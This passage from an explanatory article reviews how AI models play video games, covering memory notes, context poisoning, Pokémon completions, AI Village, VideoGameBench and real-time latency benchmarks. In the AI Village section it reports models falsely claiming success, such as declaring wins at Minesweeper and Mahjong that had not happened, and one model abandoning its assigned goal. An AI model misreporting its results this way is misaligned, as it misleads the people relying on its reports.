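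GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are terser still. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model developed its own shorthand for each game. One line recorded the turn and the character's coordinates, and noted that the character was carrying nothing and facing west. Other lines listed the exact order of the next few changes to a mechanism, or the coordinates to click for each control. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and fit more information into less text.

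### Do added memory modules help?

Programmers can also add a ready-made memory module, which decides what to store and searches the store when the model needs something. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EMemBench*, tested whether such modules help a model remember its own play. Their test, from January 2026, has three steps:

1. The model plays a game while a program logs everything that happens, including facts that the model can't see.
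2. The program generates about 80 questions from the log and computes the correct answers.
3. The same model answers them, using either the full record of what it observed or a memory module.

The games were 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game with pictures. Some questions are about a single fact, such as how many wooden swords the player had at step 120. Others are about order, location, causes or patterns, such as the longest run of upward moves. There are also trick questions about events that never happened, and the right answer to these is that the question has no answer.

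These are the percentages of correct answers for the text games:

| Model | Full record in the prompt | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 51.9 |

A-MEM, which stores linked notes, helped both smaller open models. It made no real difference to GPT-5.1, whose scores varied by several points between runs with different random seeds. Mem0 lowered the score of all three models. In Crafter, Li, Zhu and colleagues could test only A-MEM, since the other two modules don't accept images. GPT-5.1 scored 42.1% with A-MEM and 43.8% without it, while two open models gained one to three points.

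The trick questions account for part of the improvement. With A-MEM, Qwen2.5's score on them rose from 49.1% to 88.7%, but its score on questions that combine several facts hardly changed, and it got worse at recognising patterns. The trade-off is clearer with Mem0, which raised GPT-5.1's score on trick questions from 46.9% to 92.1% but cut its score on single facts from 76.7% to 43.4%. A likely explanation is that a module that stores little often finds nothing, so the model replies "not answerable", which is correct for trick questions but wrong for most others.

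Eleven people also played the text games and answered questions about their own play. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, they got 23.2% right from memory and 65.6% with the record in front of them. Playing well doesn't require remembering an exact inventory from a hundred steps earlier, so a low score here doesn't imply poor play. However, models sometimes counted attempts as successes, which would matter in a game. For example, they counted every swing at a tree when asked how often they had collected wood.

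The test probably understates the value of memory for long games. Its runs lasted at most 200 steps, short enough for the full record to fit in the prompt. The full record of a 30,000-turn game would not fit, so every way of storing it loses some information.

### When memory misleads

In an early version of Hu's experiment, a small model running on a local computer wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. The harness showed the model this note on every turn, and the model followed it rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu had to abandon the run. Hu then added to the instructions that notes are past guesses and that the model should take a concrete action to test any claim that it is stuck.

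A note that no direction works is hard to correct because it discourages the model from trying one and finding out that the note is wrong. Opus 4.6's note about the solid wall also discourages exploration, but only along one stretch of one floor. If that note were wrong, the model would lose one route but could still explore the rest of the game.

False information can also come from training. In the original Pokémon Blue, a guard lets the player through in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, the player has to bring him tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the two versions in 2025 and spent many hours looking for the tea. The mistake persisted because the harness kept a list of goals as well as the summaries, and once a false goal was in several of these places, the model kept reading it back as fact. This is known as context poisoning.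 A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to catch such errors, but it sometimes contributed to them.

For a later run, the developer told Gemini to play like a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about Pokémon. This prevented several of the mix-ups but may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge at a few critical points.

Claude had a similar problem later that year. A reader's comment on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) describes the model in its second week inside an office building, looking for an object it needed to continue. The object was lying on the floor, but Claude was convinced that it wasn't the kind of item found there, so it walked past items without picking them up.

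A model's memory can fail even if the harness deletes nothing from the history. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. The models played for up to 500 steps with the complete history in the prompt, which could exceed 100,000 tokens. They could return to any earlier point in the game but had no notes, summaries or other tools.

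As the history grew, models made false claims about it, such as having already picked up an item. In *Zork I*, models said they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had followed up, which were still in the prompt. The models also moved in loops and increasingly repeated old actions instead of making new plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done the same in Pokémon once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though its window could hold more than a million.

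Memory wasn't the main obstacle in these games, however. GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the checkpoints on average without help and 70.0% with the official hint booklets in its prompt. Progress nearly doubled even though the hints made the context longer, so much of the difficulty must have been in the puzzles.

These findings are from 2025, and Phan and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now several generations old. Such findings become outdated quickly. Two months after the post on Opus 4.5, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reported that many of that post's conclusions were already out of date. Some remedies have also become unnecessary. Anthropic had to add resets to one of its harnesses because Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it approached the end of its context window, but Opus 4.5 no longer did this.

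Newer models still make memory errors. Fable 5 kept accurate notes through 2,000 turns of FireRed, but it sometimes retested walls it should have remembered. *On getting unstuck* describes Claude's progress in Pokémon up to Opus 4.7 as steady improvement in several abilities at once, including memory and spatial reasoning, with no clear turning point. The harness also helped, for example by letting the model save screenshots to look at later, which preserve details that written notes leave out. Opus 4.7 still got stuck a lot on its way to the end of the game.

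## How did models go from getting stuck in Pokémon to finishing it?

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue came out in Japan in 1996 and are nearly the same game. The player wins eight badges by beating gym leaders, crosses a cave called Victory Road, and then fights four strong trainers (the Elite Four) and the Champion in a row. Along the way, the player must navigate a large map, notice hints in dialogue, fight turn-based battles, and solve puzzles with switches, boulders and spinning floor tiles. Many goals depend on earlier ones. For example, before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could get past a tree that blocked its way, it had to get the move Cut on a ship, catch a Pokémon that could learn it, add that Pokémon to its team and teach it the move.

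A Pokémon player loses very little by taking a long time. The game waits for the next button press, and a player whose whole team faints loses half their money and restarts at a Pokémon Center. After losing to the gym leader Misty, Gemini spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon and then won the rematch. In 2014, Twitch Plays Pokémon let viewers control Pokémon Red by typing buttons into a chat. The 1.16 million participants, according to Engadget, finished the game in about 392 hours, slightly faster than Gemini's better run of 2025. Finishing the game is therefore evidence of persistence as much as skill, and the places where a model got stuck are often more informative.

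### The main runs

Each project counts steps, actions or turns in its own way, so the numbers in this table are not on one scale.

| Date | Model and game | Harness | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Screenshots, game-state text, notes, navigation within one screen | Over 200,000 actions | Stopped with 3 badges |
| March–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Text map and helper agents, changed during the run | 106,505 actions, 813 hours | Finished |
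| From May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Text map and helper agents, fixed | 36,801 actions, 406.5 hours | Finished |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | More help than Claude had | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Yellow Legacy (hard mode) | Tools for building its own helpers | Over 160,000 turns | Finished |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | Tools for building its own helpers | About 424.5 hours | Finished |
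| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Crystal | Fairly simple, with a map | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Finished |
| From November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Simple, as on the earlier Claude stream | About 230,000 steps | 8 badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Similar | 30,000 steps to Victory Road, then months inside | Stuck in Victory Road |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Similar, plus zoom and saved screenshots | No comparable total | Finished |
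| June 2026 (announced) | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Vision-only | Not in the announcement | Finished |

### Claude in 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions before the public stream began. On the stream, it still had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions. Tom's Guide (2025) reported on the run in *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*, when Claude was still far from finishing the game.

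One obstacle was Cerulean City, where the way south leads through a house and down a path on the right. *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well as you think* (GamesRadar+, 2025) described how Claude needed dozens of hours to get through the house, then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the city. Models of that period couldn't reliably tell doors, trees, people and obstacles apart. Some accepted the wrong first Pokémon because they couldn't tell which ball on the table was which.

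The next four Claude models (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the same parts of the story faster but got no further. They were stuck for months at the Team Rocket Hideout, a basement maze full of spinning tiles, and at the gym of the fourth leader, Erika, which is behind a tree that the player has to cut down.

### The Gemini harness and its two runs

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Blue on March 28, 2025. He thought that Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far a model could get with better tools, according to his own account, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Google's Gemini Team (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, described the finished harness in detail. Besides the summaries, goal list and reviewing copy of Gemini, it had four main parts:

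- **Screen and game-state text.** Gemini received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, along with facts from the game's memory.
- **A text map.** The harness recorded every tile Gemini had discovered, with its coordinates, its type (such as water, grass or spinner) and the number of visits. It also labelled exits to other maps. Undiscovered tiles stayed hidden.
- **A pathfinder.** This was another copy of Gemini, with a prompt to simulate a search algorithm in its reasoning and check the route against the map.
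- **A boulder puzzle strategist.** Another copy of Gemini worked out sequences of pushes for the boulder puzzles in the same way.

Claude's navigation tool found routes with ordinary code, whereas Gemini's pathfinder had to find them by reasoning. The pathfinder often worked from more than 100,000 tokens of context and found routes of up to 50 actions, or 150 in extreme cases. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find simpler routes. The pathfinder therefore tested the model's ability, although the harness decided what information the model received and gave it a separate call devoted to finding the route.

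The text map gave Gemini much of the information it would otherwise have had to get from images of the screen. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. The visit counts also showed which areas Gemini had already explored, so it didn't have to keep its own record. Its 2025 completions of Pokémon Blue are good evidence that it could plan using text, but we can learn little from them about whether it could read a Game Boy screen.

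Zhang built this harness during the first run. For example, Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road by itself, and he added the strategist when it was making slow progress on the others. He writes that his changes were meant to improve Gemini's general reasoning and that, with one exception, they never gave directions for particular places. The exception was telling Gemini to speak twice to a Team Rocket member who drops a key, because of a bug in the original game. Gemini finished on May 2, after 813 hours.

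*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* (2025), written during that run, reports that Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000. It warns against treating this as a contest between models, since neither read the screen well and Gemini received the text map and more detailed labels.

The second run began on May 22 with a fixed harness. Zhang's rule was to intervene only if a limitation of the system made progress impossible, and then to fix the problem and start again. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run. It crossed the Seafoam Islands, a difficult five-floor cave that the first run had avoided. In the Safari Zone, where an entry fee buys only 500 steps, it found both required items in 5 attempts instead of 17.

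The two runs differed in more than the fixed harness. The second used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and an instruction to play like a newcomer, and the first included all the time Gemini spent with unfinished tools. Gemini still made time-consuming mistakes. It needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After some defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight to the end.

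### Gemini builds its own helpers

For the next games, Zhang removed the specialised helpers and gave Gemini tools to run code, edit a notepad and define its own agents. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini used these tools to write pathfinders, battle advisers and reusable scripts. In August 2025, Gemini completed the hard mode of Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow. It reached the Champion four times and won on the fourth. Over more than 20,000 turns around these final battles, it repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its battle adviser, sometimes adding rules and sometimes deleting most of them.

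In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro completed Pokémon Crystal, a longer game with 16 badges and a hidden final opponent called Red. *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* (Quantum Zeitgeist, 2025) reports that the battle against Red took seven hours. Gemini 3 Pro lost none of its end-game battles.

Zhang also had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Crystal with the same harness, which makes this probably the cleanest comparison of two models on record. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens. When Gemini 3 Pro finished the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges. The difference was largest in the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro first treated the pits as dangerous, but after its safer ideas failed, it stepped into one and found the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on bad assumptions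 and took 16,403 turns to get the Fog Badge.

We can't tell from a single race how much of this was luck. The harnesses also became more different during play, because each model wrote its own tools. But building useful tools was part of the task, so this was hardly an unfair advantage for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's models also finished Pokémon games. GPT-5 completed Red in 6,470 steps in August 2025, and GPT-5.1 later completed Crystal in 108 hours, only about three times as long as a human player needs.

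### Claude reaches Victory Road

The Claude stream kept its simpler harness, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to get past both the Team Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), written by people who had followed the stream, reports that Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach the Silph Co. office building and just over 50,000 to get through it. The model ignored items on the floor there, including the key card it needed, until it picked the card up on one trip for no apparent reason.

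Opus 4.5 got through most of the game fairly well but spent nearly all its time in a few places. The Safari Zone, which viewers had feared, took only 8,000 steps. It then reached the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where pressing a switch changes which barriers are open. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out the connection, wrote false conclusions in its notes, and needed 112,000 steps to find the key. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that it was in Victory Road after 230,000 steps, about 70% of them spent in Silph Co. and the mansion.

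In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches to open the way. Opus 4.5 had not solved these puzzles when Opus 4.6 replaced it in February 2026 and the game started over. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than Opus 4.5 had needed, but it too got stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, the first Claude model to do so.

Hershey had changed the Claude stream's harness again for Opus 4.7. The model could now zoom in on part of the screen and save screenshots for later. It could also queue longer sequences of button presses and press A several times in one turn during dialogue and menus. Other support was gone by then, including the second Claude that used to criticise the first, the hints for understanding the picture and some general advice. Nobody has run an older Claude model with the newer harness, so the effect of these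 changes is unknown. The zoom tool was probably not decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without it. A commenter who watched the run thinks the repeated A presses helped more, because they let Claude escape from random battles in fewer turns and used less of its context window.

Gemini had also finished Pokémon Blue about two months before Opus 4.7 finished Red, using a harness comparable to Claude's. The harness had no text map, ready-made helpers or information about which tiles were walkable, but Gemini could still write Python programs to find its way.

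### Seeing, remembering and giving up

The clearest improvement was in **vision**. Opus 4.5 recognised doors, shops and gyms as soon as they appeared, and Opus 4.7 could also recognise trees that the player can cut and, after zooming in, see which way the arrows on spinning tiles pointed. But a model can fail to use something plainly on the screen. In the Team Rocket Hideout, Opus 4.5 stood dozens of times next to two spinning tiles that led left, the only way forward. It seemed to notice them fewer than five times, because it knew that the lift it wanted was on the right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble in the same building for a similar reason, because a staircase there looks close but can only be reached by a long detour.

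Opus 4.6's failure in Victory Road is harder to classify. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes it to the model's inability to see the switches, which led it to solve the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. A commenter on the article disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6 often noticed an odd-looking tile but dismissed it as an item or decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

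The commenter's explanation seems more convincing, because a model that never detected the switches could not have written that note. If so, Opus 4.6 needed not only better vision but also to reason that the one tile that looks different is a good place to try pushing a boulder.

**Memory** improved mostly through better notes. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for the ability to push boulders. Much later it found that it needed them and used its notes to get back quickly. According to the follow-up article, this mistake would have ended the run for many earlier models. Opus 4.7 wrote down its solutions to boulder puzzles well enough to repeat them several times.

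Saved screenshots helped Opus 4.7 in smaller ways. In Cerulean City, it walked past the Pokémon Center because the building had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later Pokémon games. When it found the real shop, it looked at its saved screenshot and concluded that the earlier building had probably been the Pokémon Center.

**Willingness to drop a failed plan** is the hardest of the three to measure, but one example comes from Opus 4.5. It spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling Erika's gym and tried to cut through the roof, although the tree it needed to cut was in view. It then left and completed the Team Rocket Hideout. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

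Gemini 2.5 Pro once got trapped on a slope where walking out required pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. After four hours of walking and trying escape items, it got out by using Fly, a move for travelling between towns. The Gemini Team considers this especially good evidence of reasoning, since the trap can't occur in the normal game and no walkthrough could have described it.

Giving up sooner isn't always better. When Opus 4.7 struggled in the dark Rock Tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up caves. This was useless because the harness already marked the walkable tiles. It also wandered between dungeons it could have finished one at a time.

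Luck also helped Opus 4.7 in Victory Road. When earlier Claude models got stuck in caves, they had used the move Dig to escape, which reset the puzzles and erased their progress. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig. It could repeat its solutions so well that it would probably have finished anyway, but more slowly.

The follow-up article on Opus 4.5 draws nearly the opposite lesson, that "persistence does wonders". Viewers often declared that run hopeless and asked Hershey for help, but Claude eventually stumbled on the solution. Both lessons hold in Pokémon because a player can pursue the overall goal for months while trying one method after another, and failed attempts have almost no consequences.

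### Why steps, hours and button presses don't compare

Step counts from different harnesses aren't directly comparable, because a step is one decision by the model and each harness allows a different amount of play per decision. One step might be a single press of "up" or a walk across a whole town, so GPT-5's 6,470 steps and Gemini's 36,801 actions don't show that GPT-5 played nearly six times better. The unit also changed within the Claude stream when Opus 4.7 was allowed longer sequences. A commenter suspects that Opus 4.7 used fewer steps than Opus 4.6 but more button presses.

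Hours have a different problem, because they include the time the model spends thinking and the speed of the company's servers. From the published totals, the average time per action was:

| Run | Seconds per action |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | 40 |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | 41 |

Gemini's second run used 65% fewer actions than the first but took only 50% fewer hours. The Gemini Team reports hours because some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, act quickly but need many more actions. It recommends considering actions together with time and cost.

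Button presses are a more consistent unit. Karten and colleagues use them in their experiments, where a tool call with A, A and Down counts as three presses. This removes the advantage of packing many presses into one turn. But it doesn't count thinking, so a model that reasons for ten minutes before pressing "up" scores the same as one that answers immediately. It also credits the model for routes chosen by pathfinding code, which can be shorter than those the model would have found. Most accounts of the completed runs don't give the total number of presses.

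The games also differ. Crystal has twice as many badges as Red, and Yellow Legacy's hard mode has tougher battles. Even in the same game, models can visit dungeons in a different order or skip optional ones, so the number of steps to the fifth badge may cover different parts of the game from one run to the next.

### Claude Fable 5 and FireRed

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed FireRed, the remake of Pokémon Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. The announcement includes a sped-up video of the full playthrough.

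Fable 5 had to get everything about the current situation from the images, unlike most of the models that had finished a game earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro could play Blue with the images removed. Opus 4.7 had finished Red only a month before, with a harness that marked the walkable tiles.

The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge how well Fable 5 played: the number of steps or button presses, the playing time, the cost, the harness code and the number of attempts. The video shows that Fable 5 can finish FireRed from screenshots, but one success in one attempt would suggest a much more reliable player than one success in twenty. Hu's independent run covered only the early part of the game.

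## Why do long runs stall, and why is real-time play hard?

If a model makes the right move 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. Most of the completed Pokémon runs were longer than that, so if the game had required every step to be right, no model would have finished it. Models finish long games because they can recover from most of their mistakes, and the length of a run depends heavily on how quickly they recover.

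### How recovery changes the arithmetic

A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Say that an agent is always either working, which means making progress, or stuck. On each step, a working agent gets stuck with probability *q*, and a stuck agent escapes with probability *r*. Over a long run it gets stuck about as often as it escapes. If *w* is the share of steps it spends working, then

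*w* × *q* = (1 − *w*) × *r*

and therefore *w* = *r* ÷ (*q* + *r*).

With *q* = 0.01, the agent works for 100 steps on average before it gets stuck. The rest depends on *r*:

| Chance of escape per step (*r*) | Average steps stuck each time | Share of steps spent working | Total steps needed for 10,000 steps of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9% | 110,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 20,000 |
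| 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 11,000 |

These agents get stuck equally often per step of progress, but the slowest to recover needs ten times as many steps as the fastest. Only the ratio of *r* to *q* affects the result, so doubling the chance of escape helps as much as halving the chance of getting stuck. The agent with 99.9% accuracy looks much better by this measure, since it still spends 91% of its time working even if it loses 100 steps to every mistake.

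The calculation assumes that *q* and *r* are the same everywhere in the game, that an agent stuck for 5,000 steps is as likely to escape on the next step as an agent stuck for five, and that the only harm from being stuck is lost time. Real runs violate all of these assumptions. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of its first 230,000 steps in two buildings, so its chance of escape must have varied a lot from place to place. A false note can also make escape less likely.

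The assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes almost always holds in Pokémon, but it fails in some other games. In Minesweeper, where the player uncovers squares and has to avoid hidden mines, a single wrong click loses the game. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the run for good, an agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, no matter how quickly it recovers from its other mistakes.

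### Seven agents and no games won

AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers and common goals, let seven models choose their own games in 2025, shortly after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that each agent had a Linux computer, general mouse and keyboard tools, and access to a shared group chat. The agents had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games as possible, but they didn't win any.

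Two Claude models scored just over 3,000 points in 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles. Claude Opus 4 reached a 256 tile, three doublings short of the 2048 tile that completes the game. It also solved one of six word puzzles in Hurdle. Gemini 2.5 Pro made progress in Progress Knight, which mostly requires the player to wait. In the same year, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon games with harnesses built for the purpose.

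The agents failed in several ways, and most of the failures have one of four causes.

Models can fail at games because they misread the screen. Minesweeper was the only game GPT-5 played, and its moves were about as good as random because it couldn't see the board accurately. It kept changing the zoom level, which didn't help. Opus 4 claimed that it had won Minesweeper, with all ten mines flagged and the counter at 000, when it had flagged four and the counter showed 006. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors when models played 1990s games using only the screen. In the shooter Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash fired all its ammunition at an enemy that was already dead.

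**Long runs can stall because the model has wrong beliefs about how the game works.** Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games in AI Village and quickly gave up on most of them because it mistook its own misclicks for bugs. If it tried to drag a block with the cursor slightly off target, it concluded that the game was broken. The AI Village team told it to assume by default that problems were its own mistakes, and it did better while that instruction was at the top of its memory. But as Gemini repeatedly compressed and rewrote its memory, the instruction gradually lost its meaning, and Gemini went back to blaming bugs.

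**Repeated actions.** In *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, every model Zhang and colleagues tested identified that the door out of the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but then pressed "down" repeatedly, wherever the character was standing. Researchers call this failure to turn correct information into the right actions the "knowing-doing gap". In *Doom II*, GPT-4o walked back and forth between the same areas because it had overwritten its notes on where it had been.

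Long runs can stall when a model abandons its goal. OpenAI's o3 spent almost the whole AI Village week on spreadsheets, mainly looking for one that probably didn't exist. When the team reminded it of the goal, it played 2048 for one session and then returned to its search. It had added the new goal to its memory without deleting the old to-do items, so it kept treating them as current. GPT-5 spent one and a half of the five days making a score sheet and trying to share it. A false claim of success can also end the effort. Opus 4.1 declared that it had won Mahjong Solitaire without having matched a single pair of tiles.

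In terms of the earlier calculation, misread screens mainly raise *q*, since they turn working agents into stuck ones. Wrong beliefs and repeated actions lower *r*, because the agent either rules out the move that would free it or never tries it. After an agent abandons its goal, *r* may be close to zero until a person steps in. One cause can also lead to another. Gemini's misclicks led it to a false belief about the game, which then led it to give up, so any count of failures by cause depends partly on which of these causes the observer picks.

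Binksmith attributes much of the seven models' poor performance to weak vision and spatial reasoning. Those models are now several generations old, and both abilities have improved a great deal since. GPT-6 Astra, which completed Portal in a day, would probably win at least a few of the games the older models lost. Tetris might still be a problem. Gemini lost immediately because its harness let it act only every few seconds, and the blocks had moved by the time it responded.

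### Three hundred frames of thought

Many action games draw 60 frames per second, so if a model takes five seconds to choose an action, 300 frames pass before the action takes effect. On a Game Boy, an object that falls one pixel per frame crosses the 144-pixel-high screen in 2.4 seconds. By the time the model outputs where to shoot, the target has left the screen and something else may be in its place.

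Every part of a turn adds to the delay. At 64 tokens per second, even a 100-token reply takes about 1.6 seconds to write, or 94 frames in a game running at 60 frames per second. Zhang and colleagues note that models also take longer to respond when the harness includes earlier frames, actions and thoughts.

Delay also makes getting stuck more harmful. In a shooter, enemies keep firing while the model works out why its last move failed, so a mistake it could easily have corrected can end the run.

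### VideoGameBench with and without the clock

The full VideoGameBench test set has ten Game Boy and MS-DOS games, including Doom II, Civilization and The Need for Speed. Three are secret so developers can't prepare for them. Models receive the raw screen and a short description of the goal and controls. The rules forbid game-state text, markings on the screen and hints from people. The standard harness follows the ReAct pattern, with a few recent frames in the history and a text scratchpad. Models can press a key, press several in a row or hold one for a set time.

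To measure progress, Zhang and colleagues took images of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from walkthrough videos on YouTube. Software compares each frame of the model's game with these images. If the furthest matching checkpoint appears 5% of the way through the video, the model scores 5% for that game.

In the normal mode, most of the games keep running while the model thinks. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the game until the model has chosen its action. The published scores are from 2025, with one attempt per game:

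| Model | Ten games, real time | Three games, paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Pausing the game did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro get further. Both in real time and with pausing, it reached only one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through the platform game Kirby's Dream Land. Its score more than tripled with pausing only because the Lite version averages over three games instead of ten. Pausing did help GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached that checkpoint only when the game paused.

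Zhang and colleagues write that every model did considerably better with pausing, but the scores don't show this for three of the five models. They may have seen better play that the checkpoints were too coarse to register. The results better support their other conclusion, that the models of early 2025 played badly even with unlimited time. *Learning to play* (2025) similarly reports that no general vision-language model of the time could finish the first level of Quake, a 1996 shooter, even without limits on delay or cost.

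Some failures were more basic than poor strategy. In a practice game that required dragging a marker along a path, no model completed more than one of ten levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight of ten small mazes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five. One of the paper's authors finished all the practice games using the same frames and commands as the models, so the interface wasn't the obstacle.

### What the clock costs current models

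The five models in those tests are long out of date, and the effect of delay is much easier to see in models that can do the task when they have time. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, 20 of them games and 30 simulated websites. In one game the model steers a moving snake to five apples, and on one website it has to win a live auction without going over a price limit. The harness sends one screenshot per second and marks everything the model can interact with, which should reduce misclicks.

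They ran six of the models under three kinds of clock. The paused clock stops during thinking, as in VideoGameBench Lite. The wall clock never stops, so the task continues for as long as the model and its servers take to respond. The third kind, the token clock, charges the model for each token it generates:

delay = tokens generated ÷ 64 per second

On the token clock, a 640-token reply therefore counts as ten seconds, however fast the servers are. This measures how well a model budgets its thinking without rewarding a company for faster hardware.

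With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 70% to 34% to 24%. Both models could do most of the tasks, but often not in time, and slow servers explain only part of the drop. The best success rate on the wall clock among all 12 models was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable, completing 36% of the tasks in all three attempts.

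More reasoning helped all six models on the paused clock. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 58% there, but cut it from 16% to 8% on the wall clock. For some models, the better decisions outweighed the delay. Kimi-K3, for example, improved from 24% to 36% on the token clock when it reasoned more.

In *Import AI 479* (2026), Jack Clark summarised the results as "LLMs are very bad at low-latency tasks" and suggested that it will be a while until AI systems can play games or bid in online auctions for people. This seems right for games, where 27 human participants succeeded 72% of the time and the best model succeeded 31.7% of the time. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. At 60 frames per second, a game advances about 52 frames between a person's actions and 174 to 666 between a model's.

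The web tasks gave the opposite result. GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of them, and the human participants completed only 7.3%. Tang and colleagues think this is because models read detailed instructions faster, while people needed time to understand unfamiliar rules. People who already knew the websites would presumably have done better. Still, a slow model can meet a deadline that a person misses if most of the work is reading.

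Tang and colleagues also had an AI agent review the 2,326 failed attempts on the wall clock and assign each one a main cause. Timing accounted for 41% of the failures:

- In 19%, the model failed to adjust its thinking to the time available. In Gomoku, a board game where players try to get five in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move. It then kept checking coordinates for 12.5 seconds.
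- In 13%, it acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted. GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead with free pavement on the right, waited for one second and crashed.
- In 9%, it lost track of a change. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed a cancelled cruise to new bookings. When an update reopened the cruise, the model saw the new screen and moved on.

Most of the other failures were unfinished attempts or mistakes in operating the interface, and some of these could also happen with the clock paused.

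### Xenon 2 and the network

A hobby project from November 2026 ran into many of these problems in one game. Xenon 2 is a 1989 shooter in which a small ship flies up a scrolling landscape. Richard Astbury's *From 8086 to AI* (2026) describes using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to rebuild it as a browser game. He had the original DOS program and its graphics and level files, but no source code. He then tried to get an AI to play the rebuilt game.

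The local models didn't steer. The ship once got stuck at a rock for several minutes, which looks like a case of repeated action. The AI player did defeat a boss, however. Astbury also lists "a fairly decisive lesson about network latency" among the results.

A better or faster model can cut thinking time but not network delay, because the screenshot still has to travel to a data centre and the reply has to travel back. If the round trip takes a tenth of a second, the player loses six frames at 60 frames per second even when the model answers instantly. A model on the player's own computer avoids the trip, but it has to be small enough to run there, and small models tend to play worse. One project with one game can't settle how much each kind of delay matters, but anyone who wants a language model to play a shooter has to choose between a larger remote model and a smaller local one.

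### Three ways around the delay

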